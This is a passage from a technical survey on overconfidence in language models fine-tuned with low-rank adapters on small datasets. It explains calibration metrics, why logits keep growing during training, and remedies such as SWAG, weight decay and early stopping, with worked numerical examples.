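# Overconfidence in Language Models Fine-Tuned on Small Datasets, and Whether Bayesian Weight Averaging (SWAG) Corrects It

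## Calibration, low-rank adapters and the Bayesian vocabulary

Fine-tuning takes a language model already trained on a very large body of text and trains it further on examples of one task, often only a few hundred or a few thousand. Training on so few examples usually makes the model better at the task but also tends to make it overconfident, meaning that the probabilities it assigns to its answers are well above the rate at which those answers are right. For example, a model may assign its answers a probability of 99% and get about a third of them wrong. This is harmful when a person or program uses the probabilities to decide which answers to accept and which to check.

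Bayesian methods are one possible remedy. Ordinary training produces a single setting of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. A Bayesian method averages the predictions from a distribution over many settings. SWAG (stochastic weight averaging, Gaussian) is a Bayesian method that takes little compute and fits a Gaussian distribution to the weights that a training run passes through. *Gaussian Stochastic Weight Averaging for Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Onal, Flöge and colleagues, 2024) applies SWAG to low-rank adapters, the small added matrices through which many people now fine-tune large models. Judging whether this corrects overconfidence requires a way to measure it, and the usual measures are less straightforward than they look.

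### From logits to confidence

Consider a prompt that contains a question, four options labelled A to D, and the word "Answer:" at the end. At that point the model produces a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one). Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, keep only the logits of the four answer letters. The softmax function then turns these logits $z_k$ into probabilities that sum to one:

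$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 3, 1, 0 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.81, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04. The model chooses A, and its confidence is 0.81, the probability of that answer. A true-or-false question works the same way with two logits, and a text classifier has one logit for each class.

Confidence depends on the size of the logits as well as their order. Doubling all four leaves the answer at A but raises the confidence to 0.98, so a model can become more confident without becoming more accurate. Temperature scaling corrects confidence by also changing the size of the logits, dividing them all by one fitted number.

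Confidence here means the probability that the softmax gives to the answer, not the figure a chat model writes when a user asks how sure it is. A stated "95%" is generated text and may not match that probability. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that on a scale from 0 to 100, most stated confidences fell on two or three values, such as 95 and 100. Softmax probabilities vary continuously, and the Bayesian methods for adapters act on them.

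### Calibration and three ways to score it

A model is calibrated when its confidence agrees with its accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Formally, with $\hat{Y}$ the predicted answer, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence,

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

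Nobody can check this directly on a finite test set, because hardly any two predictions share exactly the same confidence. The usual way round is to sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare the averages. The expected calibration error (ECE) over $n$ predictions in $M$ bins is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ the share of them that are right and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ their mean confidence. ECE appears below in percentage points.

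Two other scores need no bins. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct option, averaged over questions. The Brier score takes the whole vector of predicted probabilities, compares it with a vector that has 1 for the correct option and 0 elsewhere, and averages the squared distance between the two:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i(y_i) \qquad\qquad \text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k}\bigl(p_i(k) - \mathbf{1}[k = y_i]\bigr)^2$$

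Lower is better for all three. Some papers compute the Brier score from the confidence alone; with two options this gives exactly half the value.

Here are ten invented predictions on two-option questions, seven of them right.

| Question | Confidence | Outcome | Probability of correct option | Minus log | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.99 | right | 0.99 | 0.01 each | 0.000 each |
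| 4 | 0.99 | wrong | 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.960 |
| 5 | 0.95 | right | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 6 | 0.95 | wrong | 0.05 | 3.00 | 1.805 |
| 7, 8 | 0.85 | right | 0.85 | 0.16 each | 0.045 each |
| 9 | 0.65 | right | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.245 |
| 10 | 0.65 | wrong | 0.35 | 1.05 | 0.845 |

With ten bins of equal width, six of the ten predictions fall between 0.9 and 1.0. Their mean confidence is 0.977 but only four are correct, so the model is overconfident by 31 points in that bin. Both predictions at 0.85 are correct, so it is underconfident by 15 points there. One of the two predictions at 0.65 is correct, so it is overconfident by 15 points there. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the predictions gives ECE = 0.6 × 31 + 0.2 × 15 + 0.2 × 15 = 24.6 points.

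The NLL is 0.95, and nearly half of it comes from question 4. Giving every option 0.5 would score 0.69, so by this measure the model does worse than a coin flip, even though it is right seven times in ten. Its Brier score is 0.495, slightly better than the coin's 0.5. The two scores disagree because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so one confident mistake can dominate the NLL, whereas the squared distance used in the Brier score cannot exceed 2 on any question.

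ECE takes absolute values, so it does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) therefore also reports a signed gap, mean confidence minus accuracy, which is positive when the model is overconfident. For these ten predictions, the gap is 88.6 − 70 = +18.6 points.

ECE also does not measure how accurate a model is. It is zero for the coin, for a model that always gives 0.7 and is right 70% of the time, and for a model that always gives 0.9 and is right 90% of the time. Their NLLs are 0.69, 0.61 and 0.33, and their Brier scores are 0.50, 0.42 and 0.18. NLL and Brier reward accuracy as well as calibration because they compare the prediction with the actual answer on each question. As Guo and colleagues note, the expected NLL reaches its minimum only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. But a method can lower NLL simply by getting more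 questions right, so a better NLL is not by itself proof of better calibration and must be read alongside accuracy and ECE. At very low accuracy, the scores can disagree. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) describes a case in Chinese where uniformly low confidence on mostly wrong answers earned a good Brier score, and advises against interpreting calibration where accuracy is no better than chance.

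### Why ECE is a noisy measure

The choice of bins is arbitrary, and it can change ECE even when the predictions stay the same. Regrouping the ten predictions into five bins puts the underconfident pair at 0.85 in the same bin as the six overconfident predictions above 0.9. Their errors partly cancel, and ECE drops from 24.6 to 18.6 points.

On real test sets, the number of bins has a slight to moderate effect on ECE. *Beyond the Final Layer* recomputed the ECE of a Llama 3 model on non-English exam questions and got between 22.8 and 23.3 points for every bin count from 10 to 25. Miscalibration that large is visible whatever the bin count. *Rescaling confidence* found a larger effect for the stated confidences of GPT-5.2, which are clustered. ECE differed by up to about 13% of its value between 10 and 20 bins. The confidences of fine-tuned models are also clustered, in their case near 1,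 so one or two bins hold most of the data.

Small test sets distort ECE more. Suppose a bin holds 30 questions and the model is perfectly calibrated at 0.8. The share it gets right will still differ from 80% by chance, typically by about 7 points (one standard deviation), and because ECE takes absolute values, these differences add up across bins instead of cancelling. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this by simulation. In samples of 200 predictions from a perfectly calibrated model, with confidences distributed like those of an image classifier, the standard 15-bin ECE was repeatedly large. A further simulation found that with fewer than 500 predictions, a test could reliably detect only miscalibration above 10 points, and that detecting 2 points took more than 10,000 predictions. These thresholds depend on the assumed distribution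 of confidences and on a variant of the error that squares the gaps, so for language models they are only a rough guide to the order of magnitude.

*Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives an upper bound on the bias of binned ECE that shrinks only with the cube root of the number of test questions, even with the optimal number of bins, so halving the bound takes eight times as many questions. Roelofs and colleagues found that bins holding equal numbers of predictions gave less biased estimates than bins of equal width, but equal width remains the common practice. Onal and colleagues say they report the Brier score, and base their analysis mainly on it and NLL, because ECE is noisy. That seems right for test sets of this size.

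### Low-rank adapters

A large language model consists mostly of large weight matrices, and retraining all of them is expensive. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*, freezes each pretrained matrix $W_0$ and trains a small correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

If $W_0$ is a $d \times k$ matrix, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$. The rank $r$ is small, and the constant $\alpha$ scales the correction. Training starts with random values in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so their product is zero and the model is initially identical to the pretrained one. The adapter consists of the trained matrices $A$ and $B$ from all the layers that have them.

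A low-rank adapter has far fewer trainable parameters than the matrix it adapts. A 4096 by 4096 matrix, the size of an attention matrix in Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, has 16,777,216 entries, while its rank-8 adapter has 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536, or 1/256 as many. Yang and colleagues use rank 8 with $\alpha$ = 16, adapt the output layer and the query and value matrices of the attention layers, and report roughly 6 million trainable parameters in total.

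Adapters also take little storage. Hu and colleagues calculated that a hundred fully fine-tuned copies of GPT-3 would fill about 35 terabytes, while one frozen copy with a hundred adapters would fill about 354 gigabytes. This saving makes it practical to use methods that average over many versions of a model.

Six million parameters is still a lot for a small training set. With 640 examples, there are over nine thousand trainable parameters per example, so a wide range of adapters will fit the examples about equally well.

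### Prior, posterior and the model average

Bayesian inference treats that range of adapters as something to describe. Let $\theta$ stand for the adapter weights and $\mathcal{D}$ for the training data. The prior $p(\theta)$ is a probability distribution over weights that one fixes before seeing the data, commonly a Gaussian centred on zero. The likelihood $p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the correct training answers. Bayes' theorem combines them into the posterior, the distribution over weights given the data:

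$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{p(\mathcal{D})}$$

Ordinary fine-tuning produces a point estimate, meaning a single set of trained weights. This is the maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) if training maximises the likelihood alone, and the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate if it maximises the likelihood times the prior. With a Gaussian prior, MAP training amounts to adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Papers use the two labels loosely. For example, Yang and colleagues call their standard fine-tuning MAP although they list a weight decay of zero.

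A Bayesian prediction uses the whole posterior. The Bayesian model average for a new question $x$ weights the prediction of every possible adapter by its posterior probability. Dubovik, Marszałek and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces*, write the integral and the approximation that everybody computes in its place:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\, p(y \mid x, \theta)\, d\theta \;\approx\; \frac{p(y \mid x, \theta_1) + \dots + p(y \mid x, \theta_S)}{S}$$

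Here $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_S$ are samples from the posterior; Onal and colleagues draw 15. The posterior itself is hard to compute. Even a Gaussian over 6 million weights has a full covariance matrix with 36 trillion entries, so every practical method, including SWAG, approximates the posterior.

Averaging the predictions of sampled adapters can lower confidence when the adapters disagree. If one adapter gives option A a probability of 0.99 and another gives option B 0.99, the average is about 0.5 for each. But if every adapter gives 0.99 to the same wrong option, the average is also 0.99 and the overconfidence remains. Averaging therefore helps only if the adapters disagree on questions that a single adapter would confidently get wrong.

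The same example separates two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little data: the training examples do not settle which adapter is right, and more examples would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the answers themselves, such as an ambiguous question or inconsistent labelling, and further examples would leave it where it is. A lone prediction of 0.5 could reflect either. With a posterior one can split the entropy $H$ of the averaged prediction, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are, as Dubovik and colleagues do:

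$$H[y \mid x, \mathcal{D}] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\, H[y \mid x, \theta]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I[y; \theta \mid x, \mathcal{D}]}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual adapters' predictions. The epistemic part is the remainder, which is the mutual information $I$ between answer and weights. For the two adapters that confidently disagree, the total is 0.69, of which 0.06 is aleatoric and 0.64 epistemic (the parts do not sum exactly because of rounding). If both adapters had given 0.5 to each option, the total would again be 0.69, but all of it would be aleatoric.

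### The benchmarks

Research on Bayesian adapters relies on a few question sets. According to *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), essentially all later work adopted Yang and colleagues' protocol of fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions and reporting accuracy, ECE and NLL, most often with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Task | Training examples |
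|---|---|---|
| Winogrande XS, S, M, L | choose which of two names or things fills a blank | 160; 640; 2,558; 10,234 |
| ARC-Challenge | harder grade-school science questions | 1,119 |
| ARC-Easy | easier grade-school science questions | 2,251 |
| OpenBookQA | elementary science, combining a given fact with common knowledge | about 5,000 |
| CommonsenseQA | everyday knowledge, five options | about 9,700 |
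| BoolQ | yes-or-no questions about a passage | about 9,400 |
| GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks | text classification, such as whether one sentence implies another | about 600 (WNLI) to 8,600 (CoLA) |
| MMLU subjects | exam questions in law, computer science and other fields | none; serves as unfamiliar test data |

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) built *WinoGrande* from sentences in which a small change flips the answer. In one, Robert woke at nine and Samuel at six, and the model must decide who had less time to get ready for school. Changing "less" to "more" changes the answer from Robert to Samuel. They also filtered out items that a simple classifier could solve from surface patterns. People get 94% right, and guessing gets 50%. WinoGrande is well suited to studying how the amount of training data affects confidence because it provides training sets of several sizes for the same task,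 each containing the smaller ones.

ARC is a collection of 7,787 science questions written for school tests. In *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) limited the Challenge set to questions that two simple programs both got wrong, one using text retrieval and the other using word co-occurrence.

The datasets used to measure calibration are also small. The Winogrande test labels are not public, so papers report results on the 1,267 validation questions, as *WinoWhat* (2025) explains. Yang and colleagues also test on validation splits, which have 570 questions for ARC-Easy and only 299 for ARC-Challenge. With fewer than 500 examples, Roelofs and colleagues could reliably detect only calibration errors above 10 points. A difference of two or three points of ECE between two methods on ARC-Challenge is therefore weak evidence, but a fall from 30 points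 to 5 is hard to attribute to chance.

Newer models raise a separate problem because they can already answer many of the benchmark questions before fine-tuning. Samplawski and colleagues measured a Qwen3 model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge at 91.2% before fine-tuning and 91.8% after, and found similar results on ARC-Easy, OpenBookQA and BoolQ. On the small Winogrande set, its accuracy rose from 51.1% to 76.0%. They argue that when a model learns almost nothing from fine-tuning, a Bayesian adapter becomes a compute-intensive way to adjust probabilities on questions the model could already answer, so results on Winogrande are better evidence about learning from few examples than results on ARC.

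## Why training on few examples drives confidence up

Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples makes a model overconfident for two separate reasons. First, the logits keep growing after the model already answers every training example correctly, which also makes it more confident in its wrong answers to new questions. Second, many different adapters fit the training examples about equally well but give different answers to new questions. Ordinary fine-tuning returns only one of these adapters, so the model's confidence doesn't reflect their disagreement.

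### Logits keep growing after training accuracy reaches 100%

Fine-tuning minimises cross-entropy, which is the NLL computed on the training examples. For a question with two options, let $m$ be the logit of the correct option minus the logit of the other, and let $p$ be the probability of the correct option. The loss on that question, and its slope, are

$$\ell(m) = \log(1 + e^{-m}), \qquad \frac{d\ell}{dm} = -\frac{1}{1+e^{m}} = -(1-p)$$

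The slope is negative at every value of $m$, so widening the gap always lowers the loss, even when the model already gives the right answer a high probability. A gap of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13, while a gap of 5 gives a probability of 0.993 and a loss of 0.007. The loss keeps shrinking as the gap grows but never reaches zero.

Training examples that the model gets wrong limit this growth, because larger logits raise the loss on them. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove a simple version of this. They multiply all of a model's logits by one positive factor and ask which factor gives the lowest cross-entropy on a dataset. There is a single best factor if the model gets at least one example wrong, but if it gets every example right, the loss keeps falling as the factor rises. For a model that has the same logit gap on every example and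 gets 10% of its training examples wrong, the best gap is log 9, or about 2.2, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.90.

The size of the training set matters because an adapter with six million parameters can usually fit 640 examples without error, and it is trained on each of them many times. Yang and colleagues train for 10,000 steps with four examples per step, which comes to about 62 passes through the small Winogrande set but only about four through BoolQ. In pretraining, a model typically trains on most of its text only once and cannot fit all of it. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) notes that models trained in a single pass over large datasets are often well calibrated, and that fine-tuning over many passes tends to undo this.

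### A worked example

Take a two-option task on which the model gets every training question right and 70% of the test questions right, and suppose that the two logits differ by the same amount $m$ on every question. On the other 30% of test questions the larger logit belongs to the wrong option, so

$$\text{test NLL} = 0.7\,\log(1+e^{-m}) + 0.3\,\log(1+e^{m}) = \log(1+e^{-m}) + 0.3\,m$$

| Logit gap $m$ | Confidence | Training loss | Test NLL | Test Brier score | Confidence minus test accuracy |
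|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 18 points |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 1.51 | 0.59 | 29 points |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 3.00 | 0.60 | 30 points |

Test accuracy is 70% in every row. As the gap widens, the training loss approaches zero, while the test NLL rises to five times its minimum. Once the gap passes 1.8 (a confidence of 0.86), the test NLL is worse than it would be if the model gave each class a probability of 0.5. As the gap widens further, the increase in test NLL per unit of gap approaches 0.3, the error rate. The Brier score levels off at 0.60 because its penalty is bounded.

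The slopes explain the pattern. Let $p$ now be the model's confidence. The slope of the test NLL is $p - 0.7$, or confidence minus test accuracy, and the slope of the training loss is $p - 1$, or confidence minus training accuracy. Minimising cross-entropy therefore pushes confidence towards the training accuracy, which is 100%. In a real model the gap varies from question to question, so the numbers will be less tidy.

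### How much of the theory applies to adapters

The mathematical results concern simpler models. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied linear classifiers on linearly separable data, meaning data for which some setting of the weights gets every training example right. They proved that after $t$ steps of gradient descent the weights are

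$$\mathbf{w}(t) = \hat{\mathbf{w}} \log t + \boldsymbol{\rho}(t)$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ is a fixed vector and the remainder $\boldsymbol{\rho}(t)$ grows far more slowly than $\log t$. The vector $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ points in the maximum-margin direction, the one that keeps the closest training examples as far as possible from the boundary between the classes. So the direction of the weights settles down while their length grows without limit. The training loss shrinks like $1/t$. The loss on a validation set grows at least like $\log t$ if the maximum-margin classifier gets even one validation example wrong.

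They also trained an image classifier for 4,000 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the norm of the weights doubled from 13.6 to 27.5, and the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003. The validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the validation loss more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18. Guo and colleagues saw the same divergence in another image classifier, whose test error fell from 29% to 27% while its test NLL got worse. They attribute the overconfidence to the network continuing to grow more confident after it has fitted nearly all its training data, though they say they cannot claim causality.

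Model size alone is a poor explanation for overconfidence. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the most recent image classifiers of the time were among the best calibrated. Mattei and Loureiro also point to logistic regression results in which calibration does not get steadily worse as parameters are added.

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) study a setting closer to the small-data case in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*. They assume noisy labels, so no classifier can always be right on new data, and at least as many effective parameters as training examples, so the training set is separable despite the noise. If gradient descent runs to convergence, the model's NLL on new data grows without limit and its calibration error stays above a positive constant. Stopping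 at the right moment instead makes the model calibrated as the number of examples grows.

Part of this holds for adapters without further assumptions. For any model that gets every training example right, linear or not, scaling up the logits lowers the cross-entropy. Yang and colleagues adapt the output layer, where the four answer letters correspond to four rows of the weight matrix. Multiplying those rows by a constant is a change of rank at most 4, and their adapters have rank 8, so an adapter can scale the answer logits by any factor without changing the rest of the model.

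For adapters, the logarithmic rate and the maximum-margin direction are only assumptions. Soudry and colleagues extend their theorem to deep networks in which a single layer trains and the pattern of active units stops changing. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extends the result on direction to purely linear networks of any depth. The product $BA$ on its own resembles such a network, but a real adapter sits inside a network with attention and other nonlinear steps, and training updates many such products at once. Training also stops after some thousands of steps and normally uses AdamW, a variant of Adam, instead of plain gradient descent. Soudry and colleagues show that Adam can settle on a different direction from gradient descent on the same data. None of these theorems gives the rate at which an adapter's logits grow.

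Experiments suggest that using a small adapter does little to prevent overconfidence. *HypeLoRA* (2026) compared adapters with full fine-tuning on RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, and found their calibration about equal on text classification. Freezing the matrix $A$ reduced ECE but also reduced accuracy somewhat. *Too Sure to Be Safe* (2026) varied the adapter rank in a model that detects anomalies in computer logs. Raising the rank from 4 to 32 increased the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.61 to 0.94, but the remaining errors still had confidence close to 1.

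The evidence is more mixed for free-form text. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tracked six models during fine-tuning on translation, question answering and mathematics, using the average log-probability of the generated tokens as one measure of confidence. From one epoch to the next, this measure rose for between 51% and 68% of outputs, depending on the model and task, often without the output improving. Across 216 combinations of model, task and confidence measure, fine-tuning made confidence a worse guide to which outputs were good in 112 cases and a better one in 104. This comparison depends only on how confidence ranks the outputs, so it would not detect a uniform rise in confidence. Still, the argument from logit growth is strongest where the answer is a single token or class, as in the benchmarks for Bayesian adapters.

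### Equally good fits that disagree

Many adapters fit a small training set. The random seed partly determines which one training produces, because it sets the initial values in $A$ and the order of the training examples.

Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*, illustrated the effect by repeatedly fine-tuning a language model on points in a plane, written out as text, changing only the random seed. The resulting models had similar training loss and accuracy but drew different boundaries between the classes. Each model had irregular patches of the opposite answer in different places, including regions where one would expect a confident and correct prediction. High confidence in one model therefore did not guarantee that the others agreed. Classifying points in a plane is an unusual task for a language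 model, and ordinary text may produce smoother boundaries.

Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fully fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on standard language tasks, using five seeds per task, and counted how often two runs gave the same answer. Each task below has two possible answers, so when two runs disagree, exactly one is right. Their figures therefore also show how many of a run's errors a second run would contradict.

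| Task | Mean accuracy | Two runs agree | Both right | Both wrong | Share of one run's errors that a second run contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (causes and effects) | 73.2% | 67.6% | 57.0% | 10.6% | 60% |
| WiC (word meaning in context) | 68.4% | 79.1% | 58.0% | 21.1% | 33% |
| BoolQ | 85.1% | 94.8% | 82.4% | 12.3% | 17% |

The COPA row overstates how much good fits disagree. Accuracy on COPA varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 13 points, so some runs were worse than others. The WiC runs were much closer in accuracy (a standard deviation of about 3 points) and still disagreed on a fifth of the questions. Across all 13 tasks, agreement tended to be higher with more training data, but the correlation was only 0.41.

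A point estimate shows none of this, because a single run's output doesn't distinguish questions on which other runs would disagree from those on which every run agrees. The last column also indicates how much a second run could help. On BoolQ, five out of six errors occur in both runs.

### Why the two causes need different remedies

Combining the WiC figures with the earlier example separates the two effects. Suppose every run has a logit gap of 10 on every question. A single run is wrong on 31.6% of questions, with a loss of about 10 on each, so its NLL is 3.16. Averaging the predictions of two runs gives a probability of 0.5 on the 20.9% of questions where they disagree, for a loss of 0.69 on each. The loss is still about 10 on each of the 21.1% that both get wrong. The NLL falls to 2.26, which is more than a quarter lower but still over three times the 0.69 from predicting 0.5 on every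 question.

Shrinking a single run's logit gap to 0.77, the best value for 68.4% accuracy, lowers the NLL to 0.62 without changing any answers. Limiting the logits helps far more than averaging here because it also reduces the penalty on errors that the runs share. But it gives every question the same confidence of 0.68, so it can't show which questions the runs disagree on. Combining the two methods, with a confidence of 0.5 where the two runs disagree and 0.73 where they agree, lowers the NLL to 0.60. On the COPA figures, where disagreement is greater, the same combination lowers it from 0.58 to 0.52. Using more than two runs would expose more of the errors, but not those that all runs make.

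Experiments on adapters fit this account. In *LoRA Ensembles for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023) fine-tuned adapters for LLaMA-13B on six multiple-choice datasets with 397 to 8,741 training examples. On the smallest two, drawn from MMLU, the NLL rose steeply during 20 epochs of training. Very strong weight decay prevented this rise, but averaging five adapters did not. Using both consistently gave the lowest NLL. If hidden disagreement were the whole problem, averaging should have helped much more by itself, so averaging over weights sampled with SWAG may not be enough either.

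### Early stopping, weight decay and label smoothing

Early stopping ends training before the logits have grown very large. In the theorem of Wu and colleagues, the right time to stop depends on the true parameters, which are unknown in practice, so one would normally watch the loss or accuracy on held-out validation data. Yang and colleagues say that without such data, choosing the stopping point is "difficult if not impossible". Holding out a fifth of 640 examples leaves 512 for training and 128 for validation. An accuracy near 70% measured on 128 questions has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, which will often be larger than the differences between neighbouring checkpoints.

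Even with plenty of validation data, the best stopping point for accuracy may not be the best for calibration. Soudry and colleagues recommend watching the validation error and ignoring a rising validation loss, which is sensible for accuracy but lets confidence keep rising. When Yang and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, it was still clearly overconfident on most of their datasets. Berta and colleagues split the loss into calibration error and refinement error, which is the loss that would remain after the best possible correction of the probabilities. The two errors reach their minima at different epochs, so stopping at the lowest validation loss is a compromise that minimizes neither. They propose stopping when refinement error is lowest and correcting the confidence afterwards, for example by temperature scaling. This method makes better use of a validation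 set but still needs one.

Weight decay adds a penalty on large weights, so that growth in the logits eventually costs more than it saves. Its strength matters a great deal. In the worked example, add a penalty $\tfrac{c}{2}m^2$ to the training loss. The gap then settles where

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}} = c\,m$$

The gap is 5.2 when $c$ = 0.001 and still 3.4 when $c$ is ten times as large. It falls to the calibrated value of 0.85 when $c$ = 0.35. A weak penalty leaves the gap well above that value because the gap shrinks only slowly as the penalty grows.

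Wang and colleagues also found that AdamW's default decay setting of 0.01 barely reduced overconfidence, and they needed values from 100 to 1,000. AdamW multiplies the decay setting by the step size, here 0.00005, so the default shrinks a weight by one part in two million per step, or about 0.05% over the thousand or so steps of their smallest runs. A setting of 1,000 shrinks it by 5% per step.

They applied the decay only to the matrix $B$. Since $B$ starts at zero, shrinking it pulls the model back towards its pretrained state. Decay on $A$ alone left the NLL high, and decay on both matrices lowered accuracy a lot. Even on $B$ alone, strong decay usually improved calibration but lowered accuracy somewhat. Guo and colleagues had similarly found that an image classifier's calibration kept improving with more weight decay well after its accuracy had peaked. Tuning weight decay for accuracy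 therefore tends to leave it too low for the best calibration.

Stopping training earlier acts roughly like applying stronger weight decay. Wu and colleagues compared the weights after $t$ steps of size $\eta$ with the weights that minimise the loss plus a squared penalty of strength $1/(\eta t)$. For any smooth convex loss, the two sets of weights point in directions at most 45 degrees apart, and the ratio of their lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415. A language model's loss is not convex, so for adapters this is an analogy.

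Label smoothing instead changes the training targets, for example from 1 to 0.9 for the correct option and from 0 to 0.1 for the other. The loss is then lowest when the gap between the logits is log 9, about 2.2, and rises if the gap grows further. In the worked example, this would hold the test NLL at 0.76 instead of 3.00, but confidence would still be 20 points above accuracy. Full calibration would require a target of 0.7, the test accuracy. Mattei and Loureiro mention that John Platt used an early relative of the technique in 1999. He softened the labels when fitting a correction to a classifier's scores because he was fitting it on the training data.

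The best setting for each of these remedies depends on how often the model will be wrong on new questions, which cannot be estimated from a training set on which it makes no mistakes. Strong regularisation can also reduce the benefit of averaging. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, stopping very early, or penalising predictions that differed from the pretrained model's, kept the adapters so similar that averaging them sometimes brought no further gain. This problem was smallest with weight decay on $B$, possibly because training still ran long enough for the adapters to move apart.

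## How overconfident fine-tuned models are, and what makes it worse

Published calibration figures for ordinary fine-tuning vary a great deal, even for the same 7-billion-parameter model with the same adapter settings.

### Six datasets under one recipe

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B separately on six question sets and reported results after 5,000 steps of four examples each, or 20,000 examples per set.

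| Dataset | Training examples | Passes | Accuracy | ECE | Implied mean confidence | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande S | 640 | 31 | 67.4% | 31.2 | 98.6% | 3.15 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 18 | 66.3% | 31.0 | 97.3% | 3.28 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,251 | 9 | 84.7% | 13.4 | 98.1% | 1.26 |
| Winogrande M | 2,558 | 8 | 73.4% | 23.0 | 96.4% | 1.51 |
| OpenBookQA | about 5,000 | 4 | 78.7% | 16.1 | 94.8% | 0.99 |
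| BoolQ | about 9,400 | 2 | 86.1% | 4.0 | 90.1% | 0.35 |

The mean confidence is not in the paper, so the value here is accuracy plus ECE. This is exact if the model is overconfident in every bin and slightly too high otherwise.

On Winogrande S, the NLL is more than four times the 0.69 that comes from giving both options a probability of 0.5. If nearly all of this loss comes from the 32.6% of questions the model gets wrong, the average loss on those questions is about 9.7, which means the model typically gives the correct option a probability of about 0.00006.

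ECE falls from 31 points on the smallest dataset to 4 on the largest, but dataset size isn't the only difference between the rows. The number of training steps is fixed, so halving the dataset doubles the number of passes over it. The smaller datasets are also mostly harder for the model. When confidence is near 100% on everything, ECE is roughly the error rate, so harder datasets have higher ECE.

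ARC-Easy and Winogrande M have similar numbers of examples and passes, but their ECEs are 13 and 23 points. The model is about equally confident on both, so almost all of the difference comes from its error rate, which is 15% on ARC-Easy and 27% on Winogrande M. Winogrande S and ARC-Challenge have similar error rates. Their ECEs are almost identical even though Winogrande S gets nearly twice as many passes, because the model's confidence has little room left to rise during the extra passes.

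Dividing ECE by the error rate removes most of the effect of difficulty. The resulting ratio falls from 96% for Winogrande S to 92%, 88%, 86%, 76% and then 29% for BoolQ. Overconfidence therefore declines steadily as the datasets get larger and the number of training passes falls, but nobody can tell from these six runs which matters more.

The effect of dataset size is hard to isolate because the number of training steps depends on the number of examples, the number of passes and the batch size. *Confident in a Confidence Score* tested free-form text generation with training sets of 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 examples. Dataset size made a statistically significant difference in 31 of 216 combinations of model, task and confidence measure when the number of passes was fixed, but in only 13 when the number of steps was fixed at 2,500. Part of the apparent effect of dataset size may therefore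 come from the extra steps in training on more examples. These results concern only how well confidence ranks the outputs.

### A milder result from the same model

Onal and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, with the same adapter rank, scaling constant, dropout and adapted layers as Yang and colleagues, but their point estimate is much less overconfident on OpenBookQA. The table compares it with two of Yang and colleagues' results. The first was measured at 5,000 steps. For the second, they trained on 80% of the data and chose the checkpoint with the best accuracy on the rest.

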